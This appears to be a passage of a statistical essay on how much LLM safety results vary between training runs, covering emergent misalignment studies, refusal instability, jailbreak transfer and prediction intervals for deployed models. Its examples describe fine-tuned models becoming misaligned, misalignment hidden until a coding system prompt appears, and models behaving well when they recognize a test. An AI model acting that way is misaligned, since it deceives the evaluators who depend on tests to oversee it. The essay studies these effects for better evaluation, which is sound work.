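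The choice of training data probably matters most. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became significantly misaligned, including the smallest. Some of their test sentences concern human safety, so the test may partly measure the trained behavior itself. The format of the data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment. They also found that a fine-tuned model behaves worse on prompts that the original model represents internally as similar to the training data. A study that trains on code and tests on unrelated sentences should therefore find less misalignment than one that trains on advice and tests on ordinary questions.

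Studies also differ in what they compare the fine-tuned model with. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code and on the same kind of code framed as educational. Before fine-tuning, none of the model's 400 answers were misaligned. Afterwards, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned in the versions trained on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% in those trained on educational code. Every version had therefore become misaligned compared with the original model, but insecure code had no harmful effect when the comparison was with the educational control, as in Schreiber and Goldstein's method.

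Training data with no malicious content can produce rates this low. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones, and judged 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers misaligned, respectively.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the test questions. Betley and colleagues' original GPT-4o model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. A test can miss the effect completely. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 models trained on mixtures of insecure code and harmless data looked aligned on the standard questions. With a system prompt about coding, they gave misaligned answers, and did so more often the more insecure code they had been trained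 on.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, call emergent misalignment brittle, but they did reproduce it. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, as few as 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, and further training on risky advice no longer affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the lengths were similar, the model could become misaligned again. The result was therefore brittle to answer length, which is part of the training recipe. This doesn't show whether two seeds of the same recipe agree.

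### The same rate, different behavior

Two runs with the same misalignment rate may be misaligned in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous content. For each behavior, it reports how far fine-tuning moved the model towards the worst possible rate. If a model deceives in 50% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, it has moved a fifth of the way to 100%, so the shift is 0.2. The benchmark leaves out test items from the same subject area as the training data.

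Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and compared the resulting 104 models. The usual rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions predicted the average shift well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but didn't reliably show which behaviors had changed. They found 1,317 pairs of models with practically the same rate. In a typical pair, the largest difference in any one behavior was 0.28, four times what they would expect from the choice of test items.

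For example, fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average rate of 0.00 on the eight questions across the eight models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. This agrees with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that smaller models are not consistently affected. But the same fine-tuning shifted discrimination by 0.18.

The models in each pair differed in the base model, the dataset or both, so these results do not show that seeds alone produce different kinds of misalignment. Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each of the 104 combinations, because more would have taken too much computing time. They estimated measurement error by resampling the test items of a single fine-tuned model, so the estimate does not include variation between training runs. Some of the 0.28 could therefore be seed variation that looks like an effect of the model or the dataset. Seed variation affects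 the ranking of the eight base models less, because each model's score is an average over 13 fine-tuning runs.

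## What published safety evaluations average, and what is tested before release

Like Domingues and colleagues, other safety researchers have trained each model just once. Many published safety results describe a single training run or are averages over many answers from one finished model, rather than averages over training runs.

### One training run, many answers

*SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) aims to make models give safe but useful answers to sensitive questions instead of refusing outright. A model rewrites a sensitive question to bring out the legitimate need behind it, then uses the new question to improve its answer to the original. *SHARD* then fine-tunes the model on these improved answers so that it gives them directly. The paper applies this method to seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, training each one once, with seed 42.

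For Llama-3.1-8B, a judge model found the new answer more helpful than the original on 89.7% of test prompts and less helpful on 9.1%. Retraining from several seeds was "not feasible within our compute budget", so the researchers instead kept two fine-tuned models, Llama and Phi-4, fixed and generated answers to the same 50 prompts five times. They acknowledge that this doesn't replace retraining. Llama's win rate ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%, and Phi-4's from 66.0% to 75.5%.

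Repeating the fine-tuning may have been feasible. Fine-tuning and testing the largest model took about five hours on four graphics processors, and the smaller models needed less. Once the training data existed, four more runs of all seven models would have taken less than six days on the same hardware. Repeating the pretraining would not have been feasible.

More runs would have helped to explain one odd result. When Mistral-24B rewrote the question and then its answer, the new answer won 52.6% of comparisons on one benchmark and lost 30.4%. After fine-tuning on such answers, the model lost 54.3% and won only 38.4%. Manoranjan and colleagues suggest that Mistral models may be harder to steer. An unlucky seed could also explain the result, but this is less likely because a separate run on a larger model's answers ended with similar figures (55.1% lost, 40.0% won).

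### When the verdict on a prompt changes

Erik Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* tested four existing models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests received more than one label across their 20 answers.

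These figures combine the effects of seed and temperature. When only the seed changed, 5 to 12% of prompts changed label at temperature 0, and 13 to 24% at temperature 1. Some of the changes come from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5-7B produced identical text five times for 154 of the prompts, but the judge still labeled 9 of them inconsistently. Counting partial help as refusal, which leaves fewer categories, lowers the average share of prompts that change label from 24.9% to 11.4%.

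The overall refusal rate varies much less than the verdicts on single prompts. At temperature 1, 7.4% of the least stable model's answers differed from the most common label for their prompt. If these differences are independent across the 876 prompts, the standard deviation of the model's refusal rate between sampling seeds is at most √(0.074/876), or about 0.9 percentage points. On adversarial prompts, Chang and colleagues found standard deviations of 2 to 3 points between training runs.

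Sampling noise is therefore a fairly minor problem for an average failure rate. It matters more when someone can ask the same question repeatedly and needs only one harmful answer. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and prompt in which the model complied at least once. In 69% of them, the expected number of attempts before the model complied was five or fewer.

### What the error bars include

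These two papers use 42 as a seed for three different purposes. Larsen uses it as one of the five sampling seeds. Manoranjan and colleagues use it as their post-training seed and for the random resampling of prompts in a significance test. A paper that reports a mean over "seeds" therefore needs to specify the stage at which they were used.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety researchers rarely report uncertainty, even though their test sets usually contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. In the paper's example, a model fails on 75 of 150 prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate of 41.7% to 58.3%. For 3 failures on 100 prompts, the same method gives an interval of 0.6% to 8.5%.

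Such an interval describes how one model would do on new prompts of the same kind. Beyer and colleagues count the randomness of generated answers as an additional source of noise. But if researchers sample one answer per prompt, the interval already includes that randomness, because each result depends on both the prompt chosen and the answer drawn. The interval does not include variation between training runs.

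The table compares several measures of spread, including the one that Fraser and colleagues reported for five fine-tuning runs.

| Reported measure | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues: range over five post-training seeds | Fine-tuned weights, and sampled answers at temperature 0.7 | Base model, training data, prompts |
| Manoranjan and colleagues: interval from resampling prompts | Prompts, with one sampled answer each | Fine-tuned weights |
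| Manoranjan and colleagues: spread over five sampling seeds | Sampled answers | Fine-tuned weights, 50 prompts |
| Larsen: share of prompts that change label | Sampled answers, temperature, the judge's labels | Weights, prompts |
| Beyer and colleagues: interval for a failure rate | Prompts | Weights |

Only the range over five post-training seeds includes any variation between training runs.

Manoranjan and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers that a larger model had rewritten, and its win rate was 83.4%, compared with 89.7% for the other fine-tuned model. A significance test over prompts can show that these two models differ. But the researchers want to know which kind of training data works better, and with one run of each, they can't tell how much of the 6-point gap comes from the seeds.

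### Testing the model that ships

A developer can test a model directly before release, so it doesn't need to infer the model's failure rate from other training runs. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from Oxford AIGI, a governance research group at the University of Oxford, describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Evaluators test "a fixed object", which the developer intends to ship. In physics terms, they measure the sample of interest rather than an average over samples.

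The system cards that developers publish with their models mostly fit this description. Anthropic takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results from "the final snapshots" unless otherwise noted. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic states which of the two it used for each test.

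The tested system can differ from the product even when the weights are the same. The main tests with harmful requests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use the model "without system-level safeguards", such as the classifiers that screen conversations in the finished product. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better when given the safety instructions it receives on the company's website.

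Differences between configurations of the same model can be larger than those between training runs. Beyer and colleagues ran an automated jailbreak search against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in several plausible configurations. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with the developer's recommended settings, 71% with the weights stored at lower precision, and 47% without the system message. A developer who tests one configuration and deploys another can therefore badly misjudge the failure rate, even when both use the same training run.

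### Jailbreaks made for earlier models

OpenAI compared Astra with two earlier models on a fixed set of jailbreaks, and Astra refused more often. The prompts came from attacker models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the older models to do worse. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for the refusal rates but doesn't say in its description of the test what variation they include.

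Part of Astra's advantage may come just from being a different model. Chang and colleagues found that training runs of the same recipe fail on different jailbreaks, so a second run of an older recipe would probably refuse some of the prompts that an attacker selected because they broke the first run. The same selection effect explains the lead of Jordan's best image classifiers.

Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. They are a good check on whether Astra can resist attacks it wasn't trained on, but they don't remove the selection effect if that attacker also targeted earlier models. A separate test is more convincing because its attackers adapt to the answers of the model being tested. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

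### Earlier snapshots and later versions

Outside evaluators often have to start before the final model exists. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, almost seven weeks before Anthropic released the model on November 9. It had tested a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR nevertheless names the released model in its conclusion, judging it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It also relied on information from Anthropic, including an interview with a researcher.

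An early snapshot should usually be a better guide to the released model than a separate training run, because it comes from the same run and so has the same pretraining seed and most of the same history. But a short period of further training can matter. Some of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs became significantly misaligned only near the end.

Some of the differences are deliberate. Anthropic gives outside evaluators "different iterations of the model", including versions without harmlessness training. Evaluators can use these versions to find out what the model could do if its refusals failed, but not to measure how often the released model refuses.

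The deployed model can also change after release. When OpenAI compares Astra with older models, it warns that the figures it published when those models launched "reflect the versions evaluated at that time" and that the new comparison may use later versions. One product name can therefore refer to several versions with different failure rates. If an update involves new training, the earlier test results describe a predecessor of the model now in use.

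Oxford AIGI is more concerned about models that would keep learning from their users. Suppose a coding assistant refuses a request, and the user replies that they need the answer for authorized security work. If such replies are usually honest, the assistant could gradually learn to give in even to dishonest ones. Its weights would adapt to the conversations in progress, so they would no longer be quenched disorder, and a test before release would apply only to the initial weights. The essay describes this as a future problem. In January 2026, continual learning had not yet reached the most capable models on a large scale.

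### Evidence from another model

Developers also use what they know about one model to assess another. In the simplest case, this involves no inference across training runs. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Mythos 5 and expected similar results for Fable 5 because "they are the same underlying model".

Anthropic had already assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed "no new concerning alignment properties". This argument rests partly on tests of Opus 5 and partly on the earlier judgment about a different model. The card for Mythos 5.2 seems to follow a similar approach, since *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes its section on alignment risk as a "delta", meaning a change from an earlier assessment.

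Evidence from elsewhere can also count against a new model. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" for Mythos 5.1 because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It had explained this in a risk report the month before the release. When nobody knows how much models differ, it seems sensible to apply evidence of risk from one model to another more readily than evidence of safety.

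The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks it has already assessed and found acceptable. In outline, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and have no known differences that could increase the risk. If the model qualifies, the developer can skip the independent outside evaluation for that risk.

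A second run of the same recipe would probably qualify easily, though the developer would still have to run the benchmarks on it. It would have the same architecture and safeguards as the first run, and broad benchmark scores are among the quantities that differ least between runs. A condition about "known" differences offers little protection against a difference nobody has looked for, such as the gender bias in Sellam and colleagues' BERT models.

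### Why other runs still matter

For behavior that a test can measure directly, I think the argument for testing the specific model being released is right. If that model fails on 3% of 10,000 independently drawn prompts, the standard error is about 0.17 percentage points. An average over five other training runs, however carefully measured, would rarely add much to this estimate. Variance between runs then matters mainly to researchers comparing training methods.

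The argument is weaker for failures that the tests may miss. OpenAI warns that in its own alignment tests, "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and notes that models sometimes recognize a test. Standard questions can also miss misbehavior completely, as they did in *Conditional misalignment*. To argue that a released model has no such hidden failure, a developer has to rely partly on how the training method usually turns out in other runs, which are often of smaller models and sometimes include only a single run per model.

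Published training methods raise the same problem because they are meant for other people to use. A company that applied the method of Manoranjan and colleagues to Llama-3.1-8B would get different weights from those on which the 89.7% win rate was measured. The company could test its new model before releasing it, but it would have to choose the method before it had a model to test.

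## What several training runs say about the deployed one

Before a company fine-tunes its own Llama-3.1-8B, what it can learn from published runs depends on their average failure rate and how much individual runs differ from it.

### Separating real differences from test noise

Let p_s be the true failure rate of run s, and suppose these rates vary across runs with mean μ and variance τ², the between-run variance. If we test each run on its own n prompts, with one answer to each, the measured rate differs from p_s by test noise with variance p_s(1 − p_s)/n. On average, then,

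observed variance = τ² + average of p_s(1 − p_s)/n.

If five training runs have measured failure rates of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8%, their mean is 4% and their variance is 5.5 squared percentage points. If each run answered 1,000 prompts, test noise accounts for about 0.4 of the 5.5, and τ, the standard deviation of the true rates across runs, is about 2.3 points. If each answered 100 prompts, noise accounts for about 3.8. Five models with an identical failure rate of 4% would then show at least this much variance about 22% of the time, so the runs' true failure rates may not differ at all.

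In practice, all runs usually answer the same prompts, and the variance has more parts. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained 60 small agents to pick up a ball in a grid world, tested them on the same 64 maps, and repeated every test three times with the weights fixed. With prompts in place of maps, the formula for the variance of an average over S runs, n prompts and k answers per prompt is

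variance = σ²(run)/S + σ²(prompt)/n + σ²(run × prompt)/(S·n) + σ²(answer)/(S·n·k).

The first term is the between-run variance τ² divided by S. The second arises because some prompts are harder for every run, and it cancels when we compare runs on the same prompts. The third comes from prompts that are hard for some runs and easy for others, and the fourth is sampling noise. Adding prompts shrinks every term except the first, which shrinks only with more runs.

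Drawing more answers per prompt shrinks only the last term. On a code benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for 59 to 95% of the variance in a model's results (the intraclass correlation), depending on the model. Even unlimited repetition would therefore lower the standard error by only 3 to 23%. Repetition helps more when we compare two models on the same questions, because the same questions tend to be hard for similar models and the variance between questions largely cancels. For such comparisons on a mathematics benchmark, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the standard error from the choice of questions was usually less than half that from sampling answers.

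A yes-or-no verdict can be much noisier than the rate it is based on. In the grid world, about ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rate. But the verdict on whether an agent had learned the task was 76% test noise, and Reveron-Fonseca calculated that a comparison using this verdict would need about a hundred pairs. Classifying a model as safe when its measured failure rate is below a threshold could have the same weakness.

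### Which stage the differences come from

Chang and colleagues split the variance in jailbreak failure rate across 150 models by source. The choice of pretraining data accounted for 49%, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 16% to 59% for the pretraining run.

The first stage of training also mattered most in *GSLM2* (2026), a study of speech models built by training an encoder and then a language model on its output. The encoder's training run accounted for about 67 to 98% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. The first stage doesn't always matter most, since Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which a new fine-tuning seed changed the predictions more than a new pretraining seed did.

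How closely the tested runs' average matches the deployed model's failure rate depends on which training stages they share with it. The table shows the typical gap between the average failure rate of five tested models and the failure rate of a sixth, calculated from Chang and colleagues' standard deviations (2.7 points between pretraining runs, 2.1 between post-training seeds).

| Five tested models | Deployed model | Spread among the five (points) | Typical error of their average (points) |
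|---|---|---|---|
| Five pretraining runs, one post-training seed each | A new pretraining run | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| One pretraining run, five post-training seeds | The same pretraining run, a new post-training seed | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| One pretraining run, five post-training seeds | A new pretraining run | 2.1 | 4.5 |

The company fine-tuning Llama is in the second row if the published runs also started from Llama-3.1-8B. In the third row, the spread among the five models is less than half the typical error, and no one could tell this from their results.

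### The average and the next run

Suppose S runs have mean m and standard deviation s. There are two different 95% intervals to calculate:

confidence interval for the mean of all runs: m ± t · s/√S

prediction interval for one new run: m ± t · s · √(1 + 1/S)

Here t comes from Student's t distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom and is 2.776 for five runs. For the runs at 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8%, s is 2.35 points. The confidence interval is 1.1 to 6.9%, and the prediction interval is −3.1 to 11.1%.

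More runs narrow the confidence interval towards zero width, but the prediction interval never becomes much narrower than two standard deviations either side of the mean. With a hundred runs and the same mean and spread, the confidence interval would be 3.5 to 4.5% and the prediction interval −0.7 to 8.7%. Chang and colleagues' standard error for a recipe's average falls from 3.44 points with one base model to 1.99 with three. A fourth model would still typically differ from the average of those three by about 4 points.

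In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same image generator 25 times and scored each run with ten sampling seeds. They used FID, which measures how far the generated images as a group are from real ones. The average FID was 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.438 between training runs and 0.137 between sampling seeds. The confidence interval for the mean is ±0.18, while the formula above gives a prediction interval of ±0.92. The averages of single runs ranged from 33.75 to 35.42, a spread nearly as wide as the prediction interval.

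Medical statisticians have the same problem when they combine trials whose true effects differ. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, compared eight real trials that agreed with one another to 80 invented trials that disagreed strongly. Both sets gave the same average effect with the same standard error, although a doctor should draw very different conclusions from them. They recommend reporting a prediction interval as well, and propose

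m ± t · √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the mean and t now has S − 2 degrees of freedom. This interval is for the new run's true rate, so it leaves out test noise. For our five runs with 1,000 prompts each, its upper end is 11.9%.

A failure rate can't be negative, so the lower end of these intervals suggests that the normal distribution is a poor model here. *PREDICTION LIMITS*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, warns that the formula is unreliable for small or very skewed samples and for predicting a single new value. One option it gives is to take logarithms first, which for our runs produces an interval of 0.7% to 17%. We could instead use a beta distribution, which only allows rates between 0 and 1, as *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) does for accuracies on different tasks. A beta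 distribution with the mean and between-run variance of our five runs puts 95% of runs between about 0.8% and 9.5%, though this ignores the uncertainty in that mean and variance. The upper end therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution, which five runs are too few to determine.

If the new run is no different in kind from the other five, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all six, whatever the shape of the distribution of failure rates. It therefore has a one in six chance of being the worst, which here means failing on more than 8% of prompts. We would need 19 runs to be 95% confident that the next one will be no worse than the worst so far.

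The spread is also uncertain. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three post-training seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7. For our five runs, the same method gives an interval of 1.4 to 6.7 points. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* recommends reporting an interval for τ too, because a prediction interval doesn't show this uncertainty.

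Runs that agree by luck are the most dangerous case. The standard deviation of five runs drawn from a normal distribution is less than half the true value about 9% of the time, which makes the prediction interval much too narrow. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated this problem for small numbers of trials in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*. Most of the 95% intervals covered nearly all new cases, but a minority covered far fewer, so coverage was 95% only on average.

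### Runs that go badly wrong

If most runs are fine and a few are bad, a standard deviation calculated from five good runs contains no information about the bad ones. For example, when Dufour and colleagues varied only the order of the training data, most of the image generators scored almost the same, but an occasional run was clearly worse.

We can still put a limit on how common bad runs are. If a share b of all runs is bad, the chance of seeing no bad run among S is (1 − b)^S. Setting this to 5% and solving for b gives a 95% upper bound of

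b = 1 − 0.05^(1/S).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for small drug trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that the drug is harmless.

| Training runs, none of them bad | 95% upper bound on the share of bad runs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
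| 59 | just under 5% |

The bound of 45% means that five clean runs would be unsurprising even if a large share of all runs were bad, not that nearly half are likely to be. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 clean runs, which few developers could afford. According to Chang and colleagues, each of Madaan and colleagues' ten 7B pretraining runs took about 15,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor, so 59 would take about 885,000 hours.

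A single bad run doesn't give a precise estimate of the share of bad runs either. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* interprets its low score of 68.7 as a failure that happens in roughly one run in three, but one bad run out of three is compatible with any share from about 1% to 91%.

### One set of weights for every user

Suppose 1 run in 20 fails on 2% of uses, while the other 19 never fail. The average failure rate over all runs is 0.1%. If we treat each of 1,000 uses as an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

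But as with the lopsided recipe, all the uses share one set of weights, so the true chance is 5%, the probability that the developer released a bad run. If the run is bad, about 20 of the uses fail.

| Over 1,000 uses | New training run for every use | One deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 5% |
| Standard deviation of the number of failures | 1.0 | 4.5 |
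| Chance that the next use fails, after one failure | 0.1% | 2% |

The pooled calculation treats the weights as if they could change between uses, although they are quenched. It still gives the correct expected number of failures, because expectations add even when the failures aren't independent. However, by Jensen's inequality, it matches or overestimates the chance of at least one failure, and it underestimates how many failures occur together.

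The last row of the table shows why failures are correlated across users. Two people who have never met, asking about different things, both depend on the same outcome of the same training run. One person's failure is evidence that the run was bad, so it raises the other's risk twentyfold. For any two uses, the correlation is

ρ = τ² / (μ(1 − μ)),

which here is only 0.019. But every pair of uses has this correlation, and the variance of the number of failures grows by a factor of 1 + 999ρ, or about 20.

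If a thousand companies each trained their own model by the same recipe and used it once, the pooled calculation would be right. The recipe's average failure rate is therefore the number that matters to someone concerned with all the companies together, but each company alone faces a small chance of many failures.

### Testing the deployed model

A direct test can show which kind of run the developer has. In this example, a bad model gives 150 clean answers in a row with probability 0.98¹⁵⁰, or 4.8%, while a good model always does. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model with 150 clean answers is bad falls from 5% to

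(0.05 × 0.048) / (0.05 × 0.048 + 0.95) ≈ 0.25%.

Each further 114 clean answers divide the odds by about ten, while a single failure would prove that the model is bad.

Testing the deployed model directly takes far less compute than training more runs, and it works even if we know little about how common bad runs are. Suppose the chance that the deployed model is bad starts at 45%, the upper bound after five clean runs. If a bad model fails on 2% of uses, 150 clean answers lower that chance to 3.8%. Rarer failures require more answers. If a bad model failed on only 0.02% of uses, 150 clean answers would lower the chance from 5% to just 4.9%, although a million uses of a bad model would still produce about 200 failures.

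When runs differ by degree instead of falling into two kinds, we can combine the direct test with the other runs in a weighted average:

estimate = λ · (mean of the other runs) + (1 − λ) · (measured rate of this model)

λ = test noise / (test noise + τ²)

Higgins and colleagues give this formula for estimating the effect in a single trial. If the other runs have a mean of 4% and τ is 2.3 points, with both numbers treated as known, a test of the deployed model on about 75 prompts gets the same weight as all the other runs together. With 1,000 prompts, the other runs get a weight of about 7%.

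### What a direct test cannot settle

The update to 0.25% assumes that test prompts are a random sample of real uses. If the test contains the dangerous inputs only a tenth as often as real use does, a bad model fails on 0.2% of test prompts, and 150 clean answers lower the chance of a bad model from 5% to only 3.8%. If the test contains none of those inputs, the chance stays at 5% however many prompts the developer tries.

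The model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a bad model has a 30% chance of behaving well throughout testing for this reason. After 150 clean answers, the chance that the model is bad is 1.7%, and further clean answers cannot bring it below about 1.6%. In these cases the final estimate depends heavily on the 5% we started with, which has to come from knowledge of other runs.

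Counting how many other runs pass the same test doesn't provide that knowledge, because the test misses the same kinds of failure in all of them. We need runs that people have examined in some other way. Earlier released models are one source, since months of public use can expose failures that tests missed. Researchers can also attack one run or study its internals for much longer than a release schedule allows.

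Tests on several training runs are more informative about how often another run fails than about which prompts it fails on. Chang and colleagues looked at prompts that broke a model at least nine times in ten. A model from the same pretraining run with a different post-training seed was just as vulnerable to 75% of these prompts, but a model from another pretraining run on the same data was just as vulnerable to only 61%. They conclude that a new pretraining run may need its own red-teaming, or search for attacks that work.

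Comparing training runs of the same recipe also helps estimate how much a new model benefits from being tested on old jailbreaks. On the 10% of prompts that worked best against one of Chang and colleagues' models, a model from another pretraining run of the same recipe failed about 7% less often than the first. A new model that beats its predecessor by no more than this on jailbreaks made for the predecessor may not be any safer.

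### Is the deployed model like the other runs?

All of these predictions assume that the runs are exchangeable. As Higgins and colleagues explain, this means that before seeing any results, we expect the runs to differ but have no reason to expect a higher rate from any particular one. A released model often doesn't meet this condition, because its developer selected it, made it larger or trained it differently.

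Suppose the developer tests our five runs and releases the one that scored 2%. If each run was tested on 1,000 prompts, most of the variance in scores reflects real differences between the models, and the weighted average gives an estimated true rate of about 2.1% for the released model. If each was tested on 100 prompts, most of the variance is noise and the estimate is 3.4%, so selecting the best run achieved little. Jordan's image classifiers were an extreme case of this. In either case, testing the chosen model again on new prompts gives an unbiased estimate of its true rate.

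The best run in one configuration may not be the best in another. Dufour and colleagues ranked their 25 image generators with and without guidance, a setting that makes images follow the requested category more closely. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.73, and eight generators moved five or more places.

Developers may also select a run for something other than safety. If that quality is unrelated to the failure rate, the chosen run is still exchangeable with the others with respect to failures, but otherwise the choice can favor a run that fails more often. In most of Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell, so a developer who picked the run with the lowest loss might get a more misaligned model than average.

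For a model trained on different data, we also have to account for the variation between data recipes. Chang and colleagues compared 25 recipes with different pretraining data, and the average failure rate had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across them, about the same as between runs of one recipe. If the new data differ from these recipes as much as the recipes differ from each other, the standard deviation for a single model rises from 3.4 to 4.9 points, even if we know the average over recipes exactly. These figures come from models with at most 1 billion parameters, which failed on jailbreak prompts 53% of the time on average according to an automatic judge, so they can't be applied directly to a large model that fails on 3% of prompts.

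The variance between runs can also change with the training recipe. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared how much the training seed and compression each affect gaps in speech models' performance between groups of speakers. With 460 hours of training speech, the seed had the larger effect in 23 of 30 comparisons, but with 960 hours it did in only 6. More data doesn't always reduce the spread between seeds, though, which grew by 37% from 100 to 460 hours.

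Some measures of seed variation leave out some of the variation between checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues, for example, average each run's score over its last few checkpoints before they calculate the spread between seeds. That makes sense for comparing recipes, but a developer releases a single checkpoint, so a prediction for the released model should also include the variation between checkpoints.

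Even a complete measurement of seed variation covers only part of the uncertainty. In *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025), the statistician recommends repeating the training from different starting points but describes the resulting spread as an approximate lower bound on the uncertainty. An ordinary least-squares fit, for example, reaches the same solution from every starting point, but a new dataset would give a different one. The batch of fine-tuning data mattered much more than the training seed for Sahu and Pandey's web agent. A developer who trains the released model on new data should therefore expect it to differ from earlier runs by more than the spread between seeds.
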